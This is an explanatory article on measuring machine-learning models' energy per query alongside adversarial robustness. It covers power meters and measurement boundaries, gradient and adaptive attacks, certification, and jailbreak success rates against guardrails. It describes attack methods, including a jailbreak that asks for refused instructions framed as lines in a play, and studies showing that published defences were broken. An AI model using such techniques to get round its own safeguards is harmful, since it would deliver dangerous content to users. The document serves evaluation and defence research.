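# Measuring the energy use and adversarial robustness of machine-learning models together

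## Two measurements that are rarely made together

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples, such as photographs, emails or pages of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Running the model uses electricity, and people can often find an input that makes it fail. Engineers can measure how much energy a model uses for each answer. They can also measure its adversarial robustness, which is how often it still behaves correctly while someone is trying to break it. Few of them take both measurements on the same system, even though defences against attack usually add computation, which uses more energy.

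### Energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is power added up over time. In the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*, a 40-watt light bulb uses 200 watt-hours (Wh) over five hours, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on a household bill. One kWh is 3,600,000 joules, according to Lehigh University's *Electricity, Energy Quantities, and Power Units*, so one Wh is 3,600 joules.

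A model uses energy during training, when it is fitted to data, and later during inference, when it is in service and processes new inputs. A spam filter, for example, is trained on a large collection of labelled emails and then runs inference on each new email, which takes a fraction of a second.

Energy per query is the electrical energy a system uses to answer one input, and it varies enormously. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, measured about 45 microjoules per inference on a low-power chip that sorted sensor readings for a simulated lunar rover. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh. That is 864 joules, about 19 million times as much, though the two systems do very different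 work.

These numbers also date quickly. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), energy per AI task is falling at least tenfold a year. Google's own figure fell 33-fold in one year. Meanwhile, people are taking up heavier uses, such as video generation and autonomous multi-step agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. A measurement of the extra energy a defence uses will therefore probably stay accurate somewhat longer if it is reported as a percentage of the undefended model's energy rather than in joules.

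### Attacks and defences

Attackers can interfere in either phase. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the main kinds of attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a deployed model gets it wrong, such as a stop sign doctored so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the training data. In 2008 researchers showed that they could ruin a spam filter by sending it spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary emails. After training on those messages, the filter began to reject legitimate mail. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the restrictions on a language model's outputs. For instance, a user who is refused dangerous instructions might ask for them as lines in a play.

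A defence is anything that makes such attacks less likely to succeed. In adversarial training, developers generate attacked inputs while training the model and teach it the correct answers to them. For example, the car's vision system is trained on doctored stop signs labelled "stop sign". Operators of language models often add a guardrail, a separate check on inputs or outputs that blocks harmful exchanges.

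These two defences use energy at different times. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because developers must repeatedly generate new attacks. Once trained, the network does the same arithmetic per query as an ordinarily trained network of the same size. Kaczmarek lists adversarial training among the techniques that increase the operations per inference, but that should hold only where developers also enlarge the network. A guardrail, by contrast, uses extra energy on every query.

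Any measurement of robustness needs a threat model, which states what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they can use. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of it. For images and sensor signals, the threat model usually includes a perturbation budget, written ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Kaczmarek, for example, mostly used an ε of 0.1 on a normalised scale of input current.

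Two numbers then express the result. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right and an attacker makes it misclassify 40 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 50%. The ASR is about 44% if the attacker tried only those 90 photographs, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. The ASR also depends on the attacker's goal. Kaczmarek counts an attempt as a success only if the rover's model mistakes a fault for normal operation, so a false alarm doesn't count.

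### The gap

Kaczmarek illustrates the problem with two benchmarks. MLPerf Tiny, a test suite for very small devices, covers latency and energy but has no track for adversarial robustness. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under attack but doesn't report how much energy the defence uses. A developer can look up one model's energy use and another's robustness, but may find no model with both measurements.

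A similar complaint comes from telecommunications, where operators increasingly let machine-learning models manage the radio network. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) write that the computing load of defences in this field is "usually ignored or considered exclusively in time variables", such as added latency. They say that network designers treat energy and security as independent, and that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has explored the energy use of these defences. That claim would be too strong for machine learning in general, where there are a few recent exceptions. Kaczmarek's measurements came out five months earlier, and *Towards Sustainable SecureML* (2024) had already related robustness against attack to carbon emissions.

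Latency is a poor proxy for energy, because energy is power multiplied by time and latency measures only the time. Two processors running in parallel can have the same latency as one while drawing about twice the power. In Kaczmarek's test, device latency stayed at 1.1 to 1.2 milliseconds, a difference within measurement error, while energy per inference fell from 48.2 microjoules without defences to 45.1 with all of them.

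Part of the reason for the gap must be the resources that testing requires. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to test every new defence on several attributes at once, and they concede that this makes evaluation more resource-intensive. Testing robustness alone is laborious, because the people who propose a defence should try hard to break it. Measuring energy adds a different kind of work. Energy use depends on the hardware, while robustness scores mostly carry over between machines, so researchers need access to the particular hardware and a way to read its power draw.

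### Three decisions that need both numbers

Kaczmarek notes that robots in remote places, such as the space between Earth and the Moon, often have less than 10 watts for all their computing. As a first, hypothetical example, a security camera at a remote fence has a 10 Wh battery for its model, examines one image every 30 seconds and uses 0.5 joules per image. The battery holds 36,000 joules, enough for 72,000 images, or 25 days. Intruders have learned to wear a printed pattern that hides them from the model.

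One possible defence runs five networks on every image and takes a majority vote. It lets 10% of the intruders through, and the battery lasts 5 days. Adversarial training of a single network lets 30% through but keeps the battery life at 25 days. The vote ranks first for robustness and last for energy use, but neither ranking shows whether it would work for this owner. If the owner can visit the fence only every two weeks, the vote is useless, because the camera will be off for nine days out of fourteen and every intruder will get through on those days.

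The calculation is different for a service with many users, because the guardrail runs on every prompt and hardly any prompts are attacks. Elsworth and colleagues found that a median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 Wh. Their figure already includes supporting models that classify and route prompts, so it may include some checking. If a guardrail added a tenth of that figure, 0.024 Wh per prompt, it would use 24,000 kWh a day over a billion daily prompts, equivalent to a constant draw of one megawatt.

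Whether the large guardrail justifies its energy use depends on the attack success rate. The table compares it with a hypothetical small guardrail that uses a tenth of the energy, assuming that one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt and that 20% of attempts succeed without a guardrail.

| | Small guardrail | Large guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per day | 2,400 kWh | 24,000 kWh |
| ASR with the guardrail | 10% | 5% |
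| Jailbreaks prevented per day | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Energy per jailbreak prevented | 0.24 kWh | 1.6 kWh |

The large guardrail's average energy use per prevented jailbreak understates the energy needed to prevent each additional one. Moving up from the small guardrail prevents 5,000 more jailbreaks and uses another 21,600 kWh, or 4.3 kWh each. An operator worried about rude jokes would probably stop at the small guardrail, while one worried about help with weapons would readily choose the large one. Both need the energy and the ASR to compare the two.

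When a paper or product page calls a defence "efficient", it may mean training time, latency, the number of arithmetic operations or joules, and a defence can do well on one of these and badly on another. The defence may also have been tested only against weak attacks, and one that stops only those can add very little energy use. Such defences are common. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which Tramèr and others designed attacks specifically against 13 published defences and got past all of them. Energy savings also depend on the hardware. Kaczmarek expects most of the saving on the rover's chip, which computes only when a signal arrives, to disappear on an ordinary graphics processor. To check a claim of efficiency, a reader needs to know how many joules the defence uses, on which machine, and what attacks it was tested against.

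### Why the two are hard to put together

Anyone reporting both numbers has to choose a system boundary, the list of parts whose energy counts. Elsworth and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on where to draw this boundary. For the same median Gemini prompt, they get 0.10 Wh with the narrower boundary common in earlier work and 0.24 Wh when they include the host processor and memory, idle machines and the overhead of the data centre. A difference that large could mask a guardrail's 20% overhead. They also leave out training, which is reasonable for their purpose but would make adversarial training appear to add almost no energy use.

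Robustness has no fixed value either, because it depends on how hard the attacker tries. An attack that fails after a thousand attempts may succeed after ten thousand, so a measured robust accuracy is at best an upper limit on the true one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore gives robust accuracy at a fixed ε for a series of query budgets, from 4,000 to 12,000, where a query is one call to the model under attack. Many papers give a single figure. Vassilev and colleagues call results in the field "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. A joint score that divided one paper's robustness by another's joules would have the same problem.

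Attackers can also target energy use itself. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model use more energy or time, though its answers may still be correct. This requires only the ability to query the model, with no knowledge of its internals. Average energy per query on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to energy use under attack. Losada and colleagues also worry that a defence may have a recognisable pattern of power use. An attacker who can read the pattern could work out which defence is running and switch to an attack it handles badly, or to the one that makes it use the most energy.

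Even when both measurements are sound, nobody has settled how much energy a given gain in robustness is worth. Vassilev and colleagues say that in most cases no mathematically best trade-off between accuracy and robustness exists. They recommend plotting systems against both measures and looking for the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without losing on another. The same plot works with energy on one axis. It rules out any defence that is less robust and uses more energy than another, but in the fence example it keeps both the five-network vote and the adversarially trained camera. *Towards Sustainable SecureML* proposes one possible exchange rate, a Robustness-Carbon Trade-off Index modelled on elasticity in economics, which expresses how sensitive carbon emissions are to a change in robustness. The index can show the camera's owner how steeply emissions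 rise with robustness, but the owner must still decide how much extra carbon protecting the fence is worth.

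## How a model's energy use is measured

Every energy figure for a model begins as a series of power readings. A sensor measures the voltage of a supply line and the current through it, and multiplies the two to get watts. Adding up the readings over time gives energy:

E = Σ P·Δt

P is the power at each reading and Δt is the time between readings. A device that draws 200 W for three seconds and then 300 W for two uses 600 + 600 = 1,200 joules. Dividing that total by the number of queries processed in those five seconds gives the energy per query.

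Two multiplications turn this into emissions:

Facility energy = E × PUE

Emissions = facility energy × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, each joule used for computing requires another 0.2 joules for overheads such as cooling and power conversion. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry average of 1.58 for 2020, while Elsworth and colleagues put Google's data centres at about 1.1. Carbon intensity is the grams of CO2-equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

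Any error in E carries through both multiplications. PUE covers only the building's overhead, so it doesn't correct for unmeasured parts of the server.

### One run, four correct answers

Suppose a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a large model's arithmetic, draws 300 W for 100 seconds while answering 1,000 queries. It draws 80 W when idle. The host (the processor and memory that send data to the GPU) draws another 120 W.

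| What counts | Calculation | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 300 W × 100 s ÷ 1,000 | 30 J |
| GPU minus its idle power | (300 − 80) W × 100 s ÷ 1,000 | 22 J |
| GPU and host | (300 + 120) W × 100 s ÷ 1,000 | 42 J |
| GPU, host and building, at a PUE of 1.2 | 42 J × 1.2 | 50.4 J |

The largest of these figures is 2.3 times the smallest, but all are valid. Subtracting idle power makes sense if the machine would have been on anyway. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) subtracts it, about 77 W on an Nvidia A100, when comparing small GPU programs. An operator who bought the machine for this service should count the idle power, as Elsworth and colleagues do in their wider measurement boundary.

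If a small filter runs on the host as a defence, it raises the host's draw from 120 W to 150 W, which adds 3 J per query. The GPU reading stays at 30 J, so a paper that used only that reading would report that the defence uses no energy. (If the GPU had to wait for the filter, its reading would include some extra idle energy, but none of the filter's own.) When the measurement boundary includes the host, the energy per query rises from 42 J to 45 J, or 7%.

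The boundary also changes the percentage when the defence runs on the GPU. The same 3 J is 10% of the plain GPU figure, 14% of the figure without idle power and 7% of the figure with the host. PUE multiplies both the defence's energy and the total, so it doesn't change the percentage. A percentage overhead therefore needs a stated boundary just as much as a figure in joules does.

The invented host's power draw is modest compared with a real server's. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a machine with two GPUs while a language model did coding tasks. The machine drew 1,406 W on average. The GPUs accounted for 785 W, the two host processors for 333 W and the memory for 14 W. Fans, conversion losses and smaller parts made up the other 274 W. Across three kinds of work, GPU readings alone left out 41–45% of the energy. The share will differ on other machines,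 and this one's host processors drew unusually high power.

### The instruments

| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wall meter | The whole machine, including losses in its power supply | The building's cooling; any split between programs |
| On-board power rails | One supply line on a circuit board, or the board's whole input | Whatever hangs on the other lines |
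| RAPL | The host processor and, on many models, its memory | GPU, disks, network, fans |
| NVML and nvidia-smi | The GPU board | Everything else |
| CodeCarbon | GPU and processor readings plus an estimate for memory | Power supply, fans, attached devices |
| Scaphandre | RAPL readings, divided among programs | GPU |

A wall meter sits between the plug and the socket. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, notes that a basic one sells for under €10. His had no data output, so he pointed a camera at its display and wrote software to read the digits. Large clusters need other equipment, such as metered power strips in each rack or the management sensors built into many servers.

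Small devices often have power sensors on the circuit board, and the choice of supply line, or rail, determines which components are measured. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) tested a model on Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras. While the model took in an image, the GPU rail drew 29.7 W and the processor rail drew 8.1 W. Reading the GPU rail alone would have missed about a fifth of their combined power. The board's input rail covers both.

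RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) is a set of energy counters inside Intel processors. They count in microjoules and update about once a millisecond, according to *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026). Early versions estimated power from the processor's activity. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL* (2025) reports that Intel switched to measuring it with the Haswell generation, while AMD's counterpart began with a method closer to estimation. On the two-GPU server, Luo and colleagues found that RAPL and the server's management sensors agreed on processor power to within 0.6%, but they had no external meter to check either against.

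### How far off the readings are

Nvidia's GPUs have built-in power sensors. Programs read them through NVML, the Nvidia Management Library, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs with a load that switched on and off at regular intervals, and wired an external meter to those they could physically access. Under a steady load, the sensors were off by up to about 5%. Nvidia's documentation lists an error of 5 W, but the sensor relies on a small resistor whose manufacturing tolerance is a percentage, so the error grows with the power drawn. At 700 W, a reading could be off by 35 W.

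Timing causes larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds and misses the rest. Four runs of the same program gave readings from 80 W to 200 W. When the researchers ran nine ordinary workloads once each and did not correct the readings, the energy figures were off by 39% on average. They cut this error to about 5% by repeating each workload at least 32 times or for five seconds, inserting short pauses so that the sensor caught different parts of the work, and discarding the start-up period. A filter that takes a few milliseconds per prompt is prone to these errors, so anyone measuring one should run it many times in a row.

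The software that reads the sensor also affects the measurement. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 image networks on a server with H100 GPUs and compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated laboratory meter. For individual epochs (single passes through the training data, about 12 seconds each), the correlation was only 0.64. In 39% of epochs, nvidia-smi returned ten readings or fewer instead of more than a hundred. Reading the same GPUs directly through NVML raised the correlation to 0.99. Over complete training runs, nvidia-smi also reached 0.99, so the missing readings would make comparisons of short runs unreliable but leave comparisons of long runs mostly unaffected.

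CodeCarbon is a popular software package that combines NVML, RAPL and a rule of thumb for memory. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation and found that CodeCarbon's figures were 20–30% below the wall meter's. A cruder method, multiplying the processor's rated power by the running time, gave errors from −40% to +40%. When he ran the image models on the host processor alone, the errors were more than ten times larger for nearly all the models. Those errors are in joules, and the host processor takes longer to process the same images, so the percentage errors must have grown by less.

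Kocher and colleagues found a smaller gap of 10.3% on their server, but the agreement was partly luck. CodeCarbon estimates memory power at 3 W per 8 GB, which came to 750 W for this machine. The memory actually drew 12 W. This overestimate offset the power drawn by fans and other parts that CodeCarbon doesn't measure. It would offset less on a machine with less memory. Measuring the power draw of those parts once, under a realistic load, and adding it as a constant reduced the error to 6.6%.

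A constant error doesn't affect a comparison between two systems, but the error isn't constant if one of them moves work from the GPU to the host, as a defence can. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026), which used CodeCarbon to compare ways of reading documents, argues that its comparisons hold because every result is too low by a similar amount, though it concedes that this isn't so for its processor-bound steps. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, support the argument for work that runs entirely on one GPU. They found that GPU readings and external readings rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a constant gap for the host. The missing host energy can't easily be estimated with a formula. In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025), predictions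 of a whole system's energy from NVML alone were off by 28–44%.

Dividing a machine's energy among the programs running on it is harder still. Scaphandre estimates each program's share from its use of the processor and memory. It has no GPU data, so *The Price of Prompting* (2024) paired it with nvidia-smi. CodeCarbon can track either one process or the whole machine, so two CodeCarbon figures may cover different things. Nobody can properly check per-program figures because, as *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) points out, there is no definitive way to measure the power of a single process. *Container-level Energy Observability in Kubernetes Clusters* (2025) tested Kepler, a similar tool for cloud servers, and judged its figures unsatisfactory. To measure a defence's energy use, it is safer to clear the machine of other work and measure the whole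 machine with the defence on and then off.

### What changes the result on the same meter

Even with a perfect meter, measurements of one model's energy use vary widely, in large part because of batch size, the number of queries a GPU processes together. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model has to fetch its weights (its internal numbers) from memory. *TokenJoule* (2026) puts the energy of fetching one byte on an A100 at about 105 picojoules, against 0.70 for one arithmetic operation. A typical weight takes up two bytes, so fetching it uses 210 picojoules. Applying it to one query takes two operations, or 1.4 picojoules, so the fetch uses 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Queries in a batch share each fetch, so in a batch of 150 the arithmetic uses as much energy in total as the fetch.

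Luo and colleagues saw the effect on a whole server. As traffic rose from 1 to 16 requests a second, power rose by only 16%, while energy per token fell from 2.96 J to 0.92 J. A single coding agent on the same machine used 58 J per token, because there were no other requests to share the fetches and it paused for long periods while it ran tests. Elsworth and colleagues compare two energy benchmarks, one of which fixes the batch size at one, and their results for the same Llama model differ sixfold. A defence tested one query at a time may therefore have a quite different overhead on a busy service.

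Newer hardware usually uses less energy, but not always. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia's H100 GPU with the newer B200, running language models on both under the same limits on delay. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. Its energy use ranged from 82% less than the H100's to 53% more.

Numerical precision is the number of bits a model uses for each number. In the same study, halving it from 16 bits to 8 increased energy use in all seven comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%. The 8-bit versions have less data to fetch, which should save energy, but converting the numbers takes extra steps, and small batches leave the faster 8-bit circuits underused. At batch sizes from 65 to 256, the 8-bit versions used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median saving of 11%.

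Output length matters most for language models. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, describe the GPU energy of a batch with a simple formula:

E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step

The energy used by a batch is E_fixed + N × E_step, where E_fixed is the energy for reading the prompts and setting up, N is the number of tokens in each answer, and E_step is the energy for adding one token to every answer in the batch. A small Llama model answered a batch of 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each, using 1,190 J for answers of 10 tokens and 5,930 J for answers of 512 tokens. Solving for the two unknowns gives an E_fixed of about 1,100 J and an E_step of 9.4 J. With the longer answers, total energy rose fivefold, but energy per token fell from 7.46 J to 0.72 J because the fixed part was spread over more tokens.

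Joules per token can hide the extra energy used by a defence that makes a model write more. Luo and colleagues gave a model competition mathematics problems with and without extended reasoning. Energy per token hardly changed, but reasoning made the outputs 75% longer, and energy per problem rose from 178 kJ to 313 kJ. A defence that had the model reason about safety before every answer could likewise use more energy per answer with little change per token. A test made up mostly of attacks could instead make a defence appear to save energy, because a model that refuses an attack in one sentence uses less energy than one that complies at length.

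### Stand-ins for energy

Many papers have no power readings and instead report something easier to count, usually FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a model performs on decimal numbers. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024), from the Oxford group that tested Nvidia's sensors, measured 1,200 image classifiers. Energy per image had a correlation of 0.87 with FLOPs and 0.66 with the number of weights, so FLOPs are a fair way to rank classifiers on one GPU. The common method of estimating joules from FLOPs is to divide a model's FLOPs by the GPU's top speed and multiply by its rated power. These estimates were about three times too low on average and nearly 40 times too low at worst.

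FLOPs track energy use best when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as in most large-scale training, so they are a reasonable first guide to the extra energy of adversarial training. They are a poor guide when the GPU spends its time waiting for memory. Enskat and Wiesner trained language models on an A100 and cut the batch size from 128 to 1. The share of the chip's arithmetic capacity in use fell from 28% to 0.4%, but power fell only from 307 W to 189 W. FLOPs are also a poor guide to the energy used to generate text for a single user, for the same reason.

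Latency is a fair substitute for measured energy on a device whose power barely changes. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that energy use on a Jetson was nearly proportional to running time. On a shared server, latency and energy can move in opposite directions. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token but lower the energy per token. A power cap can also reduce energy use without changing latency. When Luo and colleagues capped each GPU at 400 W, the model's reasoning took no longer than before but used less power.

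The memory a model occupies mainly determines how many GPUs it needs. Chung and colleagues compared an ordinary model of 32 billion weights with one of about 30 billion that uses only 3 billion of them for any given token. The second model needed 3.6 times less energy per token. A much larger model of the same type, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights, needed more energy than the ordinary model because it had to run on several GPUs.

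Counting output tokens is a good way to estimate energy use for one model on one machine at a steady batch size. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), a 256-token answer used about 440 J whether the prompt was 16 or 2,048 tokens long, and energy rose in proportion to the length of the answer. But many guardrails read a long exchange and output only a word or two, such as "safe". In the 10-token runs by Vellaisamy and colleagues, the fixed part made up about 92% of the energy, so a count of output tokens would have missed nearly all of it.

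### Why energy comes before carbon

At a PUE of 1.2, the hypothetical GPU and its host used 50.4 J per query, or 0.000014 kWh. The grid that supplied Kocher and colleagues emitted 381 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which works out to 5.3 milligrams per query. On a grid with a tenth of that carbon intensity, the same computation would emit 0.53 milligrams. Carbon intensity also changes by the hour, for instance when gas plants replace solar power in the evening.

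Comparing emissions in grams can therefore reverse the result. If a defence adds 10% to a model's energy use, but developers test the defended model on a grid half as carbon-intensive as the one used for the undefended model, the defence appears to cut emissions by 45%.

Rojahn and Grum (2025), in *Green AI*, distinguish location-based emissions figures, which use the local grid's average carbon intensity, from market-based ones, which account for the clean electricity a company has bought. Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based method. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, while its emissions per prompt fell 44-fold, partly because the company bought more clean energy. A defence does not affect such purchases. If its developers report energy in joules, along with the measurement boundary and the PUE, readers can calculate the emissions for their own grid and hour.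 Readers can convert reported emissions back to energy only if the developers also state the carbon intensity they used.

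## How robustness is measured, and why the result depends on the attacker's effort

A power meter can read too high or too low, but a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one, because the exact definition covers every change that the attacker may make:

Robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) × Σ min 1[f(x + δ) = y], with the minimum taken over every δ of size ε or less

Here x is one of n test inputs, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and f(x + δ) is the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an input counts as 0 if even one change succeeds.

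A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ε of 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A photograph has 3,072 colour values, so about 10^3,780 altered versions of it are within the limit. In practice, an attack tries a few thousand of them. Any failures it finds are real, but it may miss others.

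Random sampling doesn't help much in measuring adversarial robustness, because an attacker will search for failures that random tests are unlikely to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing that failure.

### Gradient attacks

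When developers train a network, an algorithm works out how the network's error, or loss, would change if each weight changed slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate the same slopes for the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses them once:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

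The attack changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Each change is tiny, but their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 3,072 colour values by a weight of about 0.01 and sums the results. An ε of 8/255 shifts each term by only 0.0003 but the total by almost 1. In the paper's test, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

FGSM needs one forward pass and one backward pass to get the gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a method built for speed rather than for finding the best attack. Its single large step can overshoot because the gradient changes along the way.

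Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling the image back whenever the total change exceeds ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and reached very similar losses each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they wrote that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst input.

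The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose robust accuracy fell from the published 47% to 44% under a later, stronger set of attacks. The conjecture fails badly for networks with misleading gradients, a problem called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a network so confident in its answers that the computer rounded nearly all its gradients to zero. PGD had no direction to follow, so the network looked robust. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its answers, restored the gradients and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

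Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, pointed out that counting image by image makes a large difference. If ten attacks each break a different 10 of 100 images, robust accuracy is 90% against any single attack but 0% when an image must withstand all ten.

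Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model's robust accuracy was 26.9%, compared with the reported 66.9%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it.

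### Attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack is the same for every model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. Adapting the attack can make a large difference. Tramèr and others broke the 13 defences mentioned earlier this way, although nearly all had already passed a test that their developers called adaptive.

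In one defence, each layer of the network passes on only its strongest signals, so that tiny changes to the image make the output jump and the gradient becomes useless. The published robust accuracy was 50%. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of another network with the same defence to 18.5%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. Their attack needed two million gradient calculations per image, at least 50,000 times as many as the original test, which used 20 to 40 steps.

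An attacker often needs only more time to break a defence. Another defence trained several networks to give different outputs from one another, so that no single change to an input would fool them all. The table shows how its robust accuracy changed as the attackers worked on it.

| What the attackers did | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, 10 steps | 48% |
| Made each step three times as large | 26% |
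| Took 50 steps | 20% |
| Took 250 steps | 10% |
| Attacked each image three times | 7% |
| Added a different kind of attack | 5% |
| Repeated that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Anyone who had stopped at 50 steps would have published 20% in good faith.

In a third case, *EMPIR* (2020) promoted a defence partly for its low computing requirements. The defence takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two with very low numerical precision, which adds less than 25% to computation and memory and nothing to training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% with 100 steps of PGD.

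Defences for language models have also proved weaker than first reported. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for the majority had been near zero in the original evaluations.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own. However, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to detect attacks that are too weak. The evaluator modifies the defence so that it definitely has adversarial examples, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure on the original defence is not evidence of robustness.

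### Certificates

Certification proves that no change to an input within a given limit can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The share of test inputs that have such a proof and are answered correctly is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

One method, interval bound propagation, follows the whole range of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer. If the score for "cat" must end up between 4 and 7 and the score for "dog" between 1 and 3, no permitted change can turn the answer from cat to dog. The calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, so they may overlap even when no successful attack exists, and the method therefore gives only a lower bound on robustness.

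Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The size of the majority determines a safe radius:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the votes, p₂ is a cautious estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. This radius limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), not the change to each pixel. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

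Both methods need a lot of computation. Bound propagation takes too much time and memory for complex networks, according to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025). Smoothing works with almost any network, but running it on 1,000 noisy copies of each input would use about 1,000 times the energy per query.

Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything would get a certificate for every input. The system can also certify a wrong answer if someone tampered with the image beforehand. However, Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one counterexample is enough to refute a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 50% already allows for failures.

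When testers have both a lower and an upper bound, they can tell from the gap how uncertain the result is. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy. The developers' own attacks had given an upper bound of 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, which left only 64 of the 10,000 test images in doubt. Large language models usually have no useful lower bound.

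### Attack success rate for language models

A tester can score an image classifier by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but scoring a jailbreak requires a judgment about whether the answer was harmful. When there are thousands of answers, another model usually makes that judgment. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) used Llama Guard, a model that labels answers safe or unsafe. Its labels matched human ratings 77.67% of the time, excluding cases that the humans marked as uncertain. That is similar to the 75.48% agreement among the three humans who rated each answer.

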